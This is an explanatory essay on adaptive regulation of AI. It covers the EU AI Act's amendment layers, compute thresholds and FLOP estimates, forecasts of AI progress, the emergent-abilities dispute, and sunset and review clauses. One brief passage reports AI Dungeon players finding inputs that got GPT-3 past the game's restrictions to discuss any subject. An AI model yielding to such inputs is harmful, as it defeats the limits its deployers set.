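# Adaptive Regulation and Delegated Authority for Unpredictable AI

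## Why regulators of AI want rules that can change

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in fields such as medicine, education and policing, and places few requirements on most other AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments, agreed on the text in December 2023, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Parts of it can change without a new law. The Commission must review it at set intervals and may alter one of its central numerical thresholds. National authorities run supervised trials of new products, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. Regulation designed in advance to be revised as evidence arrives is called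 adaptive regulation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, also takes this approach.

The drafting of the EU AI Act shows why a legislature might want rules that can change. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its drafters assumed that each AI system would have an intended purpose, and they based the level of risk on that purpose. OpenAI then released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. A system that can offer diagnoses (high risk), short stories (low risk) and computer code (risk varies by use) doesn't fit a single risk level. The popularity of these systems surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament adopted a draft that took account of them in June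 2023, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Chapter V of the final Act attaches duties to the model itself, regardless of how it is used.

The legal scholar Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that legislators could rebuild the Act only because they had not yet adopted it, and that if they had finished before November 2022, the EU would have had a law with the wrong foundations. That seems right about the foundations, but it seems to overstate a little how much ChatGPT surprised the drafters. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, the French presidency of the Council circulated a compromise text with a new title on "general purpose AI systems", such as those for speech recognition, translation and question answering (Council of the EU, 2022). As Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains, that draft covered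 such systems where they might end up in high-risk uses and gave their makers a subset of the high-risk duties. So the drafters had anticipated the category, but they had not yet written rules that depended on how capable a model is.

### Who can change which rule

How hard a rule is to change depends a great deal on where lawmakers put it. EU rules on AI sit in four layers.

| Layer | Example | Who can change it | Legal force |
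|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The AI Act's definition of an "AI system" | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Binding |
| Delegated act | A new value for the Act's training threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Binding |
| Guidance | The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | The Commission alone | Not binding, but the Commission enforces the Act in line with it |
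| Technical standard | A standard on quality management for AI providers | The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Voluntary, but conformity can create a presumption of compliance |

The European Parliament and Council used the top layer in July 2026, when they amended the Act by passing *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Delegated acts are narrower, allowing the Commission to amend or supplement only "non-essential" parts of a statute. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying a law and cannot alter its text. The American equivalent of the delegated layer is a regulation that an agency writes under powers from Congress or a state legislature.

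Guidance is the easiest to revise. The European Commission consulted the public on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in April 2025 and published them in July. Before publishing, it changed a central number because it had decided that some of its reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. It can amend or withdraw the guidelines at any time, but they have limited authority because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively.

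But lower layers of rules are not always faster. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, due by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. In the Omnibus, Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

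### Training compute and FLOP

The number that lawmakers most often want to be able to change is an amount of training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, after each pass. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers.

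The Commission's guidelines offer two ways to estimate it. For a typical large language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six comes from counting. For each token the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about twice that again to work out how the parameters should move, so two operations plus four. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

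The other way is to count hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

that is, the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed they actually reached. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations a second running at half that rate. It comes to about 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the same chips would keep ten thousand of them busy for about eleven weeks.

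Legal duties depend on these figures. The European Commission's working assumption is that a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. *Article 51* of the Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 belongs to the most capable class, models "with systemic risk", whose makers must also run evaluations, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, at 10^26.

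Regulators use training compute as a measurable proxy for a model's capability or risk, mostly for practical reasons. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, which a developer can estimate before training ends, whereas the full range of a model's abilities may only become clear after release. The Commission considered listing the capabilities that make a model general-purpose but concluded that this was not feasible. It still calls compute an "imperfect proxy", since a model that only transcribes speech can take 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the general-purpose threshold, and still fall outside the category. Compute can also understate a model's capability, because when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one (a technique known as distillation), the guidelines leave the large model's compute out of the small one's total.

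In *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators called their number an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. If a better algorithm achieves the same ability with a tenth of the arithmetic, a fixed threshold starts to miss models that it should cover. The recital also defines "high-impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard changes every time a stronger model comes out, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric itself as well as its value.

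### Collingridge's dilemma

This worry is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, argued that a society can avoid a technology's harms only if people know what the harms will be and can still change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, when control is easy, nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

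Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but no one could have predicted smog or leaded petrol. Decades later the smog was obvious, but by then cities, jobs and other industries had grown up around the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that people can't alter a mature technology without altering many others that depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes how political constituencies also form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

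Collingridge thought better forecasting would not work and recommended corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations serve the same purpose. Adaptive regulation applies this advice to rules, whereas Collingridge was writing about the technology itself. An agency that can lower a threshold quickly has a corrigible rule, but the technology may be as entrenched as ever if hospitals and banks already depend on the models the rule covers.

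Collingridge admitted that corrigibility is expensive, and the philosopher Croy (1996) based an objection on this in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. How much corrigibility is worth paying for depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could forecast. Croy argued that without such a forecast, Collingridge's advice is useless in a particular case, since the errors might turn out to be trivial. Croy's own view was that ignorance comes in degrees. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908, and the case for paying for flexibility should vary accordingly. Similarly, anyone who wants flexible laws because the future is unknowable still has to know something about it to say how flexible those laws should be.

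### What counts as adaptive regulation

A law is adaptive if the legislature settles beforehand who watches for problems, what prompts a revision, who may make it and which parts are open to it. An ordinary amendment, such as the Omnibus, does not make a law adaptive, since any parliament can amend any statute. Schrepel scored eight EU digital laws on roughly those questions. The AI Act does fairly well on some of them. The Commission must reassess the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and other parts every four years. But the definition of an "AI system" cannot be changed by delegated act, so if technology outgrows it, Parliament and the Council would have to change it themselves.

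Three other approaches resemble adaptive regulation but differ from it. One is "future-proof" law, which lawmakers write as broad principles so that it will still fit later cases. Its text stays the same while courts and agencies reinterpret it, which works as long as new cases are variations on old ones. Schrepel's counterexample is the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The draft deliberately avoided narrow technical terms but still could not accommodate ChatGPT, because it sorted AI systems by purpose and reinterpreting its words could not change that.

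Voluntary codes can change even faster, since companies write their own. Several AI developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to add a specific safeguard once a model shows a specific ability. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany finds these commitments promising but insufficient because they do not bind every lab, carry no penalties, and let private firms decide what is safe enough. In the EU, though, a developer can use a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets binding duties.

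Adaptive regulation lets regulators tighten rules as well as loosen them, unlike deregulation. The two are easy to confuse, partly because companies that want lighter rules tend to praise flexibility. Schrepel warns that a law regulators can only tighten will over-regulate, and that one they can only loosen invites capture by the industry. The Omnibus is not itself an adaptive mechanism, but it changed rules in both directions. It delayed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, and it banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, a prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026.

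Lawmakers can choose from four main designs. They can make a law expire on a set date unless they renew it (a sunset clause), or keep it in force but require an assessment by a set date (a review clause). They can let an agency change a threshold or a list within limits set by statute. They can set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited schemes in which firms test products, sometimes under relaxed rules. And they can establish a standing body that tests models, collects reports and tells rule-makers what it finds. Skladany favours a further device, the trigger, which can be part of any of these designs. A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that changes a rule automatically. For example, safety duties could rise once models pass a certain benchmark.

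### The argument for delegation

The designs do not all hand power to an agency. A sunset clause sends the question back to the legislature, and a trigger leaves nobody to decide anything on the day. The case for delegated authority, in which a legislature gives an agency or executive the power to make or change rules within set limits, therefore needs more than the observation that AI is hard to predict. In its simplest form it has four premises:

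1. Nobody can forecast AI capabilities well enough to fix detailed rules now.
2. Rules fixed now will therefore misfire, at serious cost.
3. Legislatures cannot correct those rules in time.
4. A delegated body will notice the errors and correct them sooner than a legislature would, and no worse.

If all four premises hold, legislatures should write the aims and limits of AI law and leave the detail to a body that can revise it. Someone who accepts the other premises but doubts that legislatures are too slow has reason to prefer a statute with a review or expiry date. The last premise combines several claims, since a body might notice an error but lack the will or legal power to fix it, or might fix it quickly but badly.

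## What can and cannot be foreseen about AI progress

The first two premises were that AI is too hard to forecast for detailed rules, and that such rules will therefore fail to work as intended. How far these premises hold depends on what the people writing a rule have to forecast. For a compute threshold, they have to forecast the path of one number, which is much easier than forecasting which abilities future models will have in order to list the dangerous ones.

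*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, set out this difference nine months before ChatGPT was released. It starts from loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. Loss falls along a regular curve, known as a scaling law, as developers add computing power, data and parameters in the right proportions, so they can estimate a larger model's loss before training it. On average, models with lower loss also perform better on most tasks.

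Performance on a single task can be harder to predict than general improvement. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version got 80% right. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than conditions on a given day. They also saw a policy problem, because companies can count on general improvement and so keep building, while nobody knows beforehand what the next model will be able to do.

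### Five kinds of surprise

"AI is unpredictable" can mean at least five things, and each is a problem for a different sort of rule.

- The pace changes, because a trend speeds up or stalls. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the yearly gain on one broad index of AI ability more than doubled. Changes like this upset rules that contain a date or a number.
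- A model has an ability that experts did not expect. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested trying another. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the training compute, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) recount in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Lists of dangerous abilities are exposed to this.
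- A proxy stops tracking capability. Training compute is a weaker guide now that developers get large gains from methods they apply after the main training run, and from letting a model compute for longer on each question, a change that Xavier (2026) discusses in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. A law may then cover the wrong models.
- An incident exposes a failure that nobody had planned for. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that made it discuss any subject, so the game gave them back-door access to the whole model. Rules that specify particular safeguards can miss failures like this one.
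- People find a new use. Ganguli and colleagues found that language models could work as simple recommendation systems with very little adaptation, and that they got better at it with size. A law that sorts systems by intended purpose, as the EU's 2021 draft did, has trouble with this.

Testing before release can reveal some unforeseen abilities, but a language model accepts any input, so others may stay hidden until somebody happens to type the right thing. Ganguli and colleagues thought this problem would grow with scale, because larger models are harder to characterise.

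### The dispute over emergent abilities

Unexpected abilities have caused the most argument. Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed more than twenty cases. The training compute at which these abilities appeared ranged from about 10^20 FLOP, for a method of adding eight-digit numbers, to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for the Word in Context benchmark. It also varied between model families, with three-digit arithmetic appearing at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in GPT-3 and at 10^23 in Google's LaMDA. If that is typical, even a single ability does not appear at the same amount of compute in every model family.

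Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers keep score. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

A steady rise in p then looks like a sudden rise in accuracy. GPT-3's addition scores make a good illustration. If the answer has three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. That is still a large improvement, but it doesn't come from nowhere. (The formula assumes that errors on different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.)

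"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that apparent sudden jumps in ability can result from how models are scored. When the researchers rescored the same GPT-3 outputs on two arithmetic tasks by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they generated more test questions, even the small models turned out to be above chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

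This was strong evidence against the idea that models change abruptly inside, but researchers have since found reasons not to drop emergence altogether. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of models saved at intermediate points in training, on two multiple-choice exams, using ordinary accuracy and two continuous scores, including the one that Schaeffer and colleagues had favoured. On all three, performance improved only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), however, quotes a study that attributed the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. A 2026 overview, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness as contested.

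The dispute matters less to a regulator than it might seem. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting when an all-or-nothing score will rise sharply by measuring the smooth quantity in small models and extrapolating it. That could give useful warning, but only if somebody already has the right test and a smooth score for it. Wei and colleagues had looked at loss on six of the emergent tasks and found that it improved while the visible scores stayed flat, as expected if the mirage argument is right, but they still couldn't tell from it when the scores would rise.

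Often the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, quotes the observation that people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. Similarly, a model's recipe for a pathogen may be harmless until it is fully correct, even if the model improves smoothly up to that point. So even if the mirage argument is completely right, it makes it easier to predict when known dangers will appear but doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

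### Trends that held, and one that broke

Training compute has been fairly easy to extrapolate. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, according to research cited in the law journal article. At that rate, it would grow tenfold, from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to California's 10^26, in about a year and a half.

Forecasts of when the growth would end have been less accurate. A 2018 estimate put the end between 2022 and 2028. When researchers repeated the analysis in 2022 with better data, they put it between 2030 and 2040.

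Capability can be tracked too, if one averages over enough tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models, the best score has risen along a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. Epoch fitted the line to record-setting models up to June 2026. No new model broke the record in the following two months, and the best score fell about two points behind the line. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, and two other models ranked above it, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief*. The line had projected about 167 for that week, so the best score was within about a point of it, or closer.

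Before September 2024, though, the index had risen by only about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 would have given an expected best score of about 144. The actual best score was 162.5, which is higher by about three years of progress at the old rate. A rule-maker in early 2024 with good data and a sensible method could still have made a badly wrong forecast.

An average can also hide a fast change in one skill. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six months. On Epoch's trend, the general index rises about 7 points in six months.

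### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI progress could also depart from the trend if models speed up the research that produces their successors. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent months inside Anthropic studying the pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that the findings led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

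Google, by contrast, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), though it also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. A test by Epoch AI also suggests limits to this automation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

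One company's progress can speed up a lot while the industry's best score stays near its trend line, which may explain some of the apparent contradiction. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to June 2026. But Anthropic started the second period about three points behind the leader.

The cause is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

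(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds progress up by about 46%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, so the two tend to rise together. Tadepalli's estimate is that, once one counts the extra compute, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, against the 80% that METR attributed to it.

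Outsiders can't easily determine how much AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also records that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. A legislature working from public sources would know less than METR did, and even METR's interval runs from a modest acceleration to a tripling.

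### Risk, uncertainty and unforeseen possibilities

We can distinguish three kinds of ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their odds. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down this year, but it has a good idea how many will. Under uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the odds. Finally, some possibilities are unforeseen, meaning nobody has listed them.

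For 1 January 2027, Epoch's projections give a 90% interval of about 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model, a range equal to eight or nine months of progress. These odds assume that the trend continues, so they leave out the chance that it changes. Epoch's equivalent band for the older, slower trend was fine until that trend changed. The first reasoning model on the new trend, o1-mini, falls inside the older band, so in September 2024 it could have passed for a good result on the old trend. Its successor o1, three months later, is clearly outside the band.

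AI progress over the next several years is uncertain. The OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress. Xavier notes that the OECD does not assign them probabilities and considers the evidence too weak to rule any out. Xavier concludes that public bodies need rules that stay usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. That seems sensible, though the framework Xavier proposes for meeting this requirement has not yet been tested.

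Total training compute and average scores have been predictable for a year or two at a time, which is long enough to be useful in a law. Particular abilities, incidents and uses are harder to foresee, as is how long a trend will last. For example, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models because their possibility was not foreseen. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), Schrepel takes this episode as proof that "emergence defeats prediction", and treats AI as a complex system whose properties nobody can anticipate. That goes too far, since it is mostly possible to predict where a current trend will be next year.

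How much harm a wrong forecast does depends on what the forecast is used for. If a rule bans models above a compute threshold, setting the threshold wrong can do serious harm. If crossing the threshold only obliges the developer to test the model and report the results, which is roughly what the law journal article recommends when it calls the threshold a filter, then covering too many models leads to some unnecessary tests. Covering too few is worse, because a dangerous model may escape scrutiny. Some duties hardly rely on forecasts at all. For example, a company can report serious incidents that nobody predicted.

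### Which design suits which belief

A legislature can hold different beliefs about different parts of the same law, and each belief favours a different design.

If legislators think a trend is predictable, they can write a schedule of changes into the statute, so that no agency has to decide anything and companies know years ahead what will apply to them. But legislators must first choose which trend the rule should follow. To keep covering only models near the frontier, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise four- or fivefold a year, to around 2 × 10^26 after two years. To keep covering models of the same ability, it would have to fall. The law journal article cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, which would bring the threshold down to about 1.6 × 10^24 over the same two years. The two schedules would then be more than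 a hundredfold apart. Forecasting can't settle which to use, because that depends on whether the law is aimed at the newest models or at a fixed level of danger. Either schedule would also go wrong if the pace changed as it did in 2024.

A rule with a trigger takes effect when a stated condition is met, so it suits developments that people can describe but cannot date. If a stricter rule starts when a test shows that a model can help with a cyberattack, nobody has to predict when that will happen. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a trigger for "dramatic acceleration". The company says it will treat the condition as met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the condition. *AI is dramatically accelerating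 AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Tadepalli's argument bears on whether AI is a plausible cause. Defining the condition beforehand therefore did not make it obvious whether it had been met. A trigger removes the need for a later decision only if people can measure its condition, using evidence that somebody outside the company can see.

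Neither a schedule nor a specific trigger can cover a possibility that nobody has imagined. Schrepel wants several kinds of actor, including national authorities and civil society groups, to be able to start a review once predetermined thresholds are met. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that prediction is hopeless, since somebody has to choose the thresholds. A broad trigger, such as a mandatory review after any serious incident, avoids part of the difficulty because it doesn't specify the cause. But somebody must still work out what the new rule should say, and the law has to leave room for that judgement. Unforeseen possibilities are therefore the best reason for discretion, whether it is given to an agency or to a legislature that can act quickly. They are a stronger reason for discretion over the parts of a law that new developments can make outdated, such as its lists of abilities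 and uses, than over a number that follows a trend.

Some legislators doubt that a rule is needed at all, perhaps because they think that progress will level off, as in the OECD's most cautious scenario, or that the feared harm will never appear. Schedules, triggers and agency powers are a poor answer to this doubt because the law stays in force if nobody acts. With an expiry date, the law lapses if nobody acts, so its supporters have to make their case again with the evidence available by then. An expiry date is a poor choice for someone who expects sudden new abilities, since the law could lapse shortly before it was needed. Choosing the date also requires some estimate of how fast AI will progress. If Epoch's current trend continued, the best models would score about 28 points higher by the time a two-year law came up for renewal, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o in May 2024 and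 GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026.

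## Sunset clauses and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law, an agency or a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires somebody, usually the executive, to assess a law by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the assessment finds. If nobody acts, for example because the legislature is deadlocked, a law with a sunset clause lapses, while a law with a review clause continues.

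The default matters because it is hard for legislatures to pass anything. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that renewing an American federal law takes the same steps as passing a new one, and that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a bill. A permanent law can therefore outlive most of its support, while a temporary one needs a new majority every few years.

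The idea of laws that expire is much older than modern regulation. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit, arguing that it would make legislators debate the army regularly and vote on it in public, which would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. James Madison replied that each expiry would bring lobbying and instability.

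### What an expiry date changes

Gersen's main argument for sunsets is that a legislature deciding again in three years will know at least as much as it does now. That second chance is valuable if the first decision was probably wrong, but if it was probably right, renewal takes effort, gives opponents an opening and teaches lawmakers little. Sunsets therefore suit subjects where uncertainty is high.

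Gersen thought they suited newly recognised risks best of all. People tend to overestimate a danger that has just become vivid, such as terrorism after September 2001, and politicians often can't resist the pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act without making a frightened judgement permanent. (People may also underestimate a risk until it first does harm, as Gersen concedes, and then the pressure to act may be justified.)

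A sunset clause lets legislators reconsider a law in light of new information, but they may ignore that information when it arrives. A temporary law is also a poor test of how companies would respond to a permanent one. If a tax break lasts two years, firms will rush to claim it, and lawmakers will overestimate the effect of a permanent one. If a law demands expensive changes and will probably lapse, firms will put them off, and lawmakers will underestimate what a permanent law would do. For instance, an AI developer might not hire a permanent testing team to comply with a two-year rule. Gersen concludes that expiry dates work better when the new evidence doesn't depend on the law's own effects, as with scientific research.

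Kysar (2011), a critic of temporary laws, argues that sunsets don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, who studied a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, warn that people may have to pay to switch twice, once into the rule and once out of it, and that lawmakers may write a temporary law less carefully.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has done the most to connect this debate with technology, arguing that when regulators can't make informed predictions about an innovative product, they should consider limiting how long a new rule lasts or where it applies. *The Innovation State* (2015), a short essay on the same work, proposes sunset clauses, "sunrise" clauses, which control when a rule begins, and experimental regulations. The essay recommends experimenting in favour of innovation when the doubt is about which rules are best, but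 explicitly excludes doubt about risks to public health or safety. This exception covers much of the argument over frontier AI, where people disagree about how dangerous the models are as well as how to regulate them.

Sunset clauses also shift power, because they put items on a future legislature's agenda even if its leaders don't want them there. Gersen cites a finding that in 1992 about 56% of congressional committee chairs faced significant constraints on their agendas because of expiring laws. Sunset clauses also give the legislature more control over an agency, which must return to have its powers renewed. Delegation has the opposite effect, because it protects a policy from later legislators and leaves it open to drift inside the agency. A legislature that worries more about how the agency will act than about how its own successors will act therefore has a reason to prefer an expiry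 date.

The effect on lobbying is harder to work out. Suppose a law is worth v a year to an industry, and the industry values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent law is worth

v / (1 − δ)

and a law that lasts n years is worth

v(1 − δ^n) / (1 − δ)

so the temporary law is worth a share 1 − δ^n of the permanent one. If δ is 0.9, a two-year law is worth 19% as much as a permanent law, and a five-year law 41%. (This ignores the chances of renewal and repeal, as Gersen's simplest case does.) An industry should therefore spend less to win a temporary law. But a lower price also lets in smaller groups that couldn't have afforded to lobby for a permanent law, and legislators may do better out of a series of short deals than out of one long one. Gersen doesn't think theory can say whether total lobbying goes up or down.

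One advantage of repeated renewals is that they let a legislative committee punish lobbyists who mislead it. This seems important for AI, where companies know far more about their models than legislators do. A lobbyist may never need the committee's help again after a permanent law passes, but if the law expires in three years, the committee can punish the deception when the lobbyist returns to seek renewal.

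### The record outside AI

The first American state sunset law passed in 1976, and half the states eventually adopted some version, usually to force periodic reviews of their agencies. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes how reviewers recommend that the legislature let a law or board expire, keep it with changes, or leave it alone. Enthusiasm faded quickly, as reviews took up a lot of agencies' and committees' time and legislators saw uncertain or few benefits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, thought sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway.

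A more recent statistical study, Jones and Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is more favourable. It found that sunsets on whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though the size of the gains varied a lot between states. Sunsets on individual rules helped only where legislators reviewed the rules seriously and the rules actually lapsed unless renewed by a vote. Where legislators renewed rules out of habit, the expiry dates were symbolic.

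The federal record is mixed too.

| Federal law | Original term | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy Act of 1800 | Five years | Repealed it after three |
| Independent counsel provisions, 1978 | Five years | Renewed them several times, then let them lapse |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | Ten years | Let it lapse |
| About half the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | To the end of 2005 | Extended them briefly, then renewed most in March 2006 |
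| Targeted jobs tax credit | Short terms | Extended it despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring |
| Tax exclusion for employer-paid legal services | Short terms | Let it lapse in 1992 |

Gersen had no comprehensive study to draw on, and these examples are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate a renewal rate. They do rule out the two simplest views, that Congress renews everything and that expiry dates end most laws. A renewal rate would also be hard to interpret, since lawmakers should renew good laws. The jobs credit is more informative, because Congress had the evidence that a sunset is supposed to produce and kept the credit anyway.

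During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments put sunset clauses into emergency laws so that restrictions would last no longer than necessary. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's study *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* treats reviews of those laws as central to whether the clauses worked. That makes sense, since an expiry date forces a vote but gives legislators no information about whether to renew the law.

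EU lawmakers use review clauses widely but have no common definitions or guidelines for drafting them. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission's system for reviewing laws compares well with those of the member states. The auditors examined reviews that four Commission departments carried out between 2013 and 2016. According to the summary in *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation*, full evaluations were well managed but other kinds of review had weaknesses. The European Parliament's research service keeps a rolling checklist of review clauses. The 2024 edition, *Review clauses in EU legislation* by Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, covers the period in which the EU adopted the AI Act.

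### The AI Act's review clause

The AI Act's review clause is a good example of the loose vocabulary that the auditors criticised. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, as its online guide to the Act sets it out, the Commission must variously "assess", "evaluate and report", and report on an "evaluation and review". The main duties are these:

| Due date | What the Commission must examine |
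|---|---|
| Every year after the Act came into force | Whether to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add or widen the areas that high-risk uses fall under, whether to change the list of systems with transparency duties, and how to improve supervision |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has enough powers and resources |
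| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has gone |

For the evaluation due in 2028, the Commission must look at national authorities' money and staff, the fines member states have imposed, the available technical standards, and how many companies have entered the market. The AI Office must develop an "objective and participative" method for judging risk, and the Commission must take account of the findings of Parliament, the Council and other bodies.

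The Commission can act on its findings by delegated act to add, change or remove high-risk uses within the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and law enforcement. Parliament and the Council must amend the Act to add a new area or a new ban.

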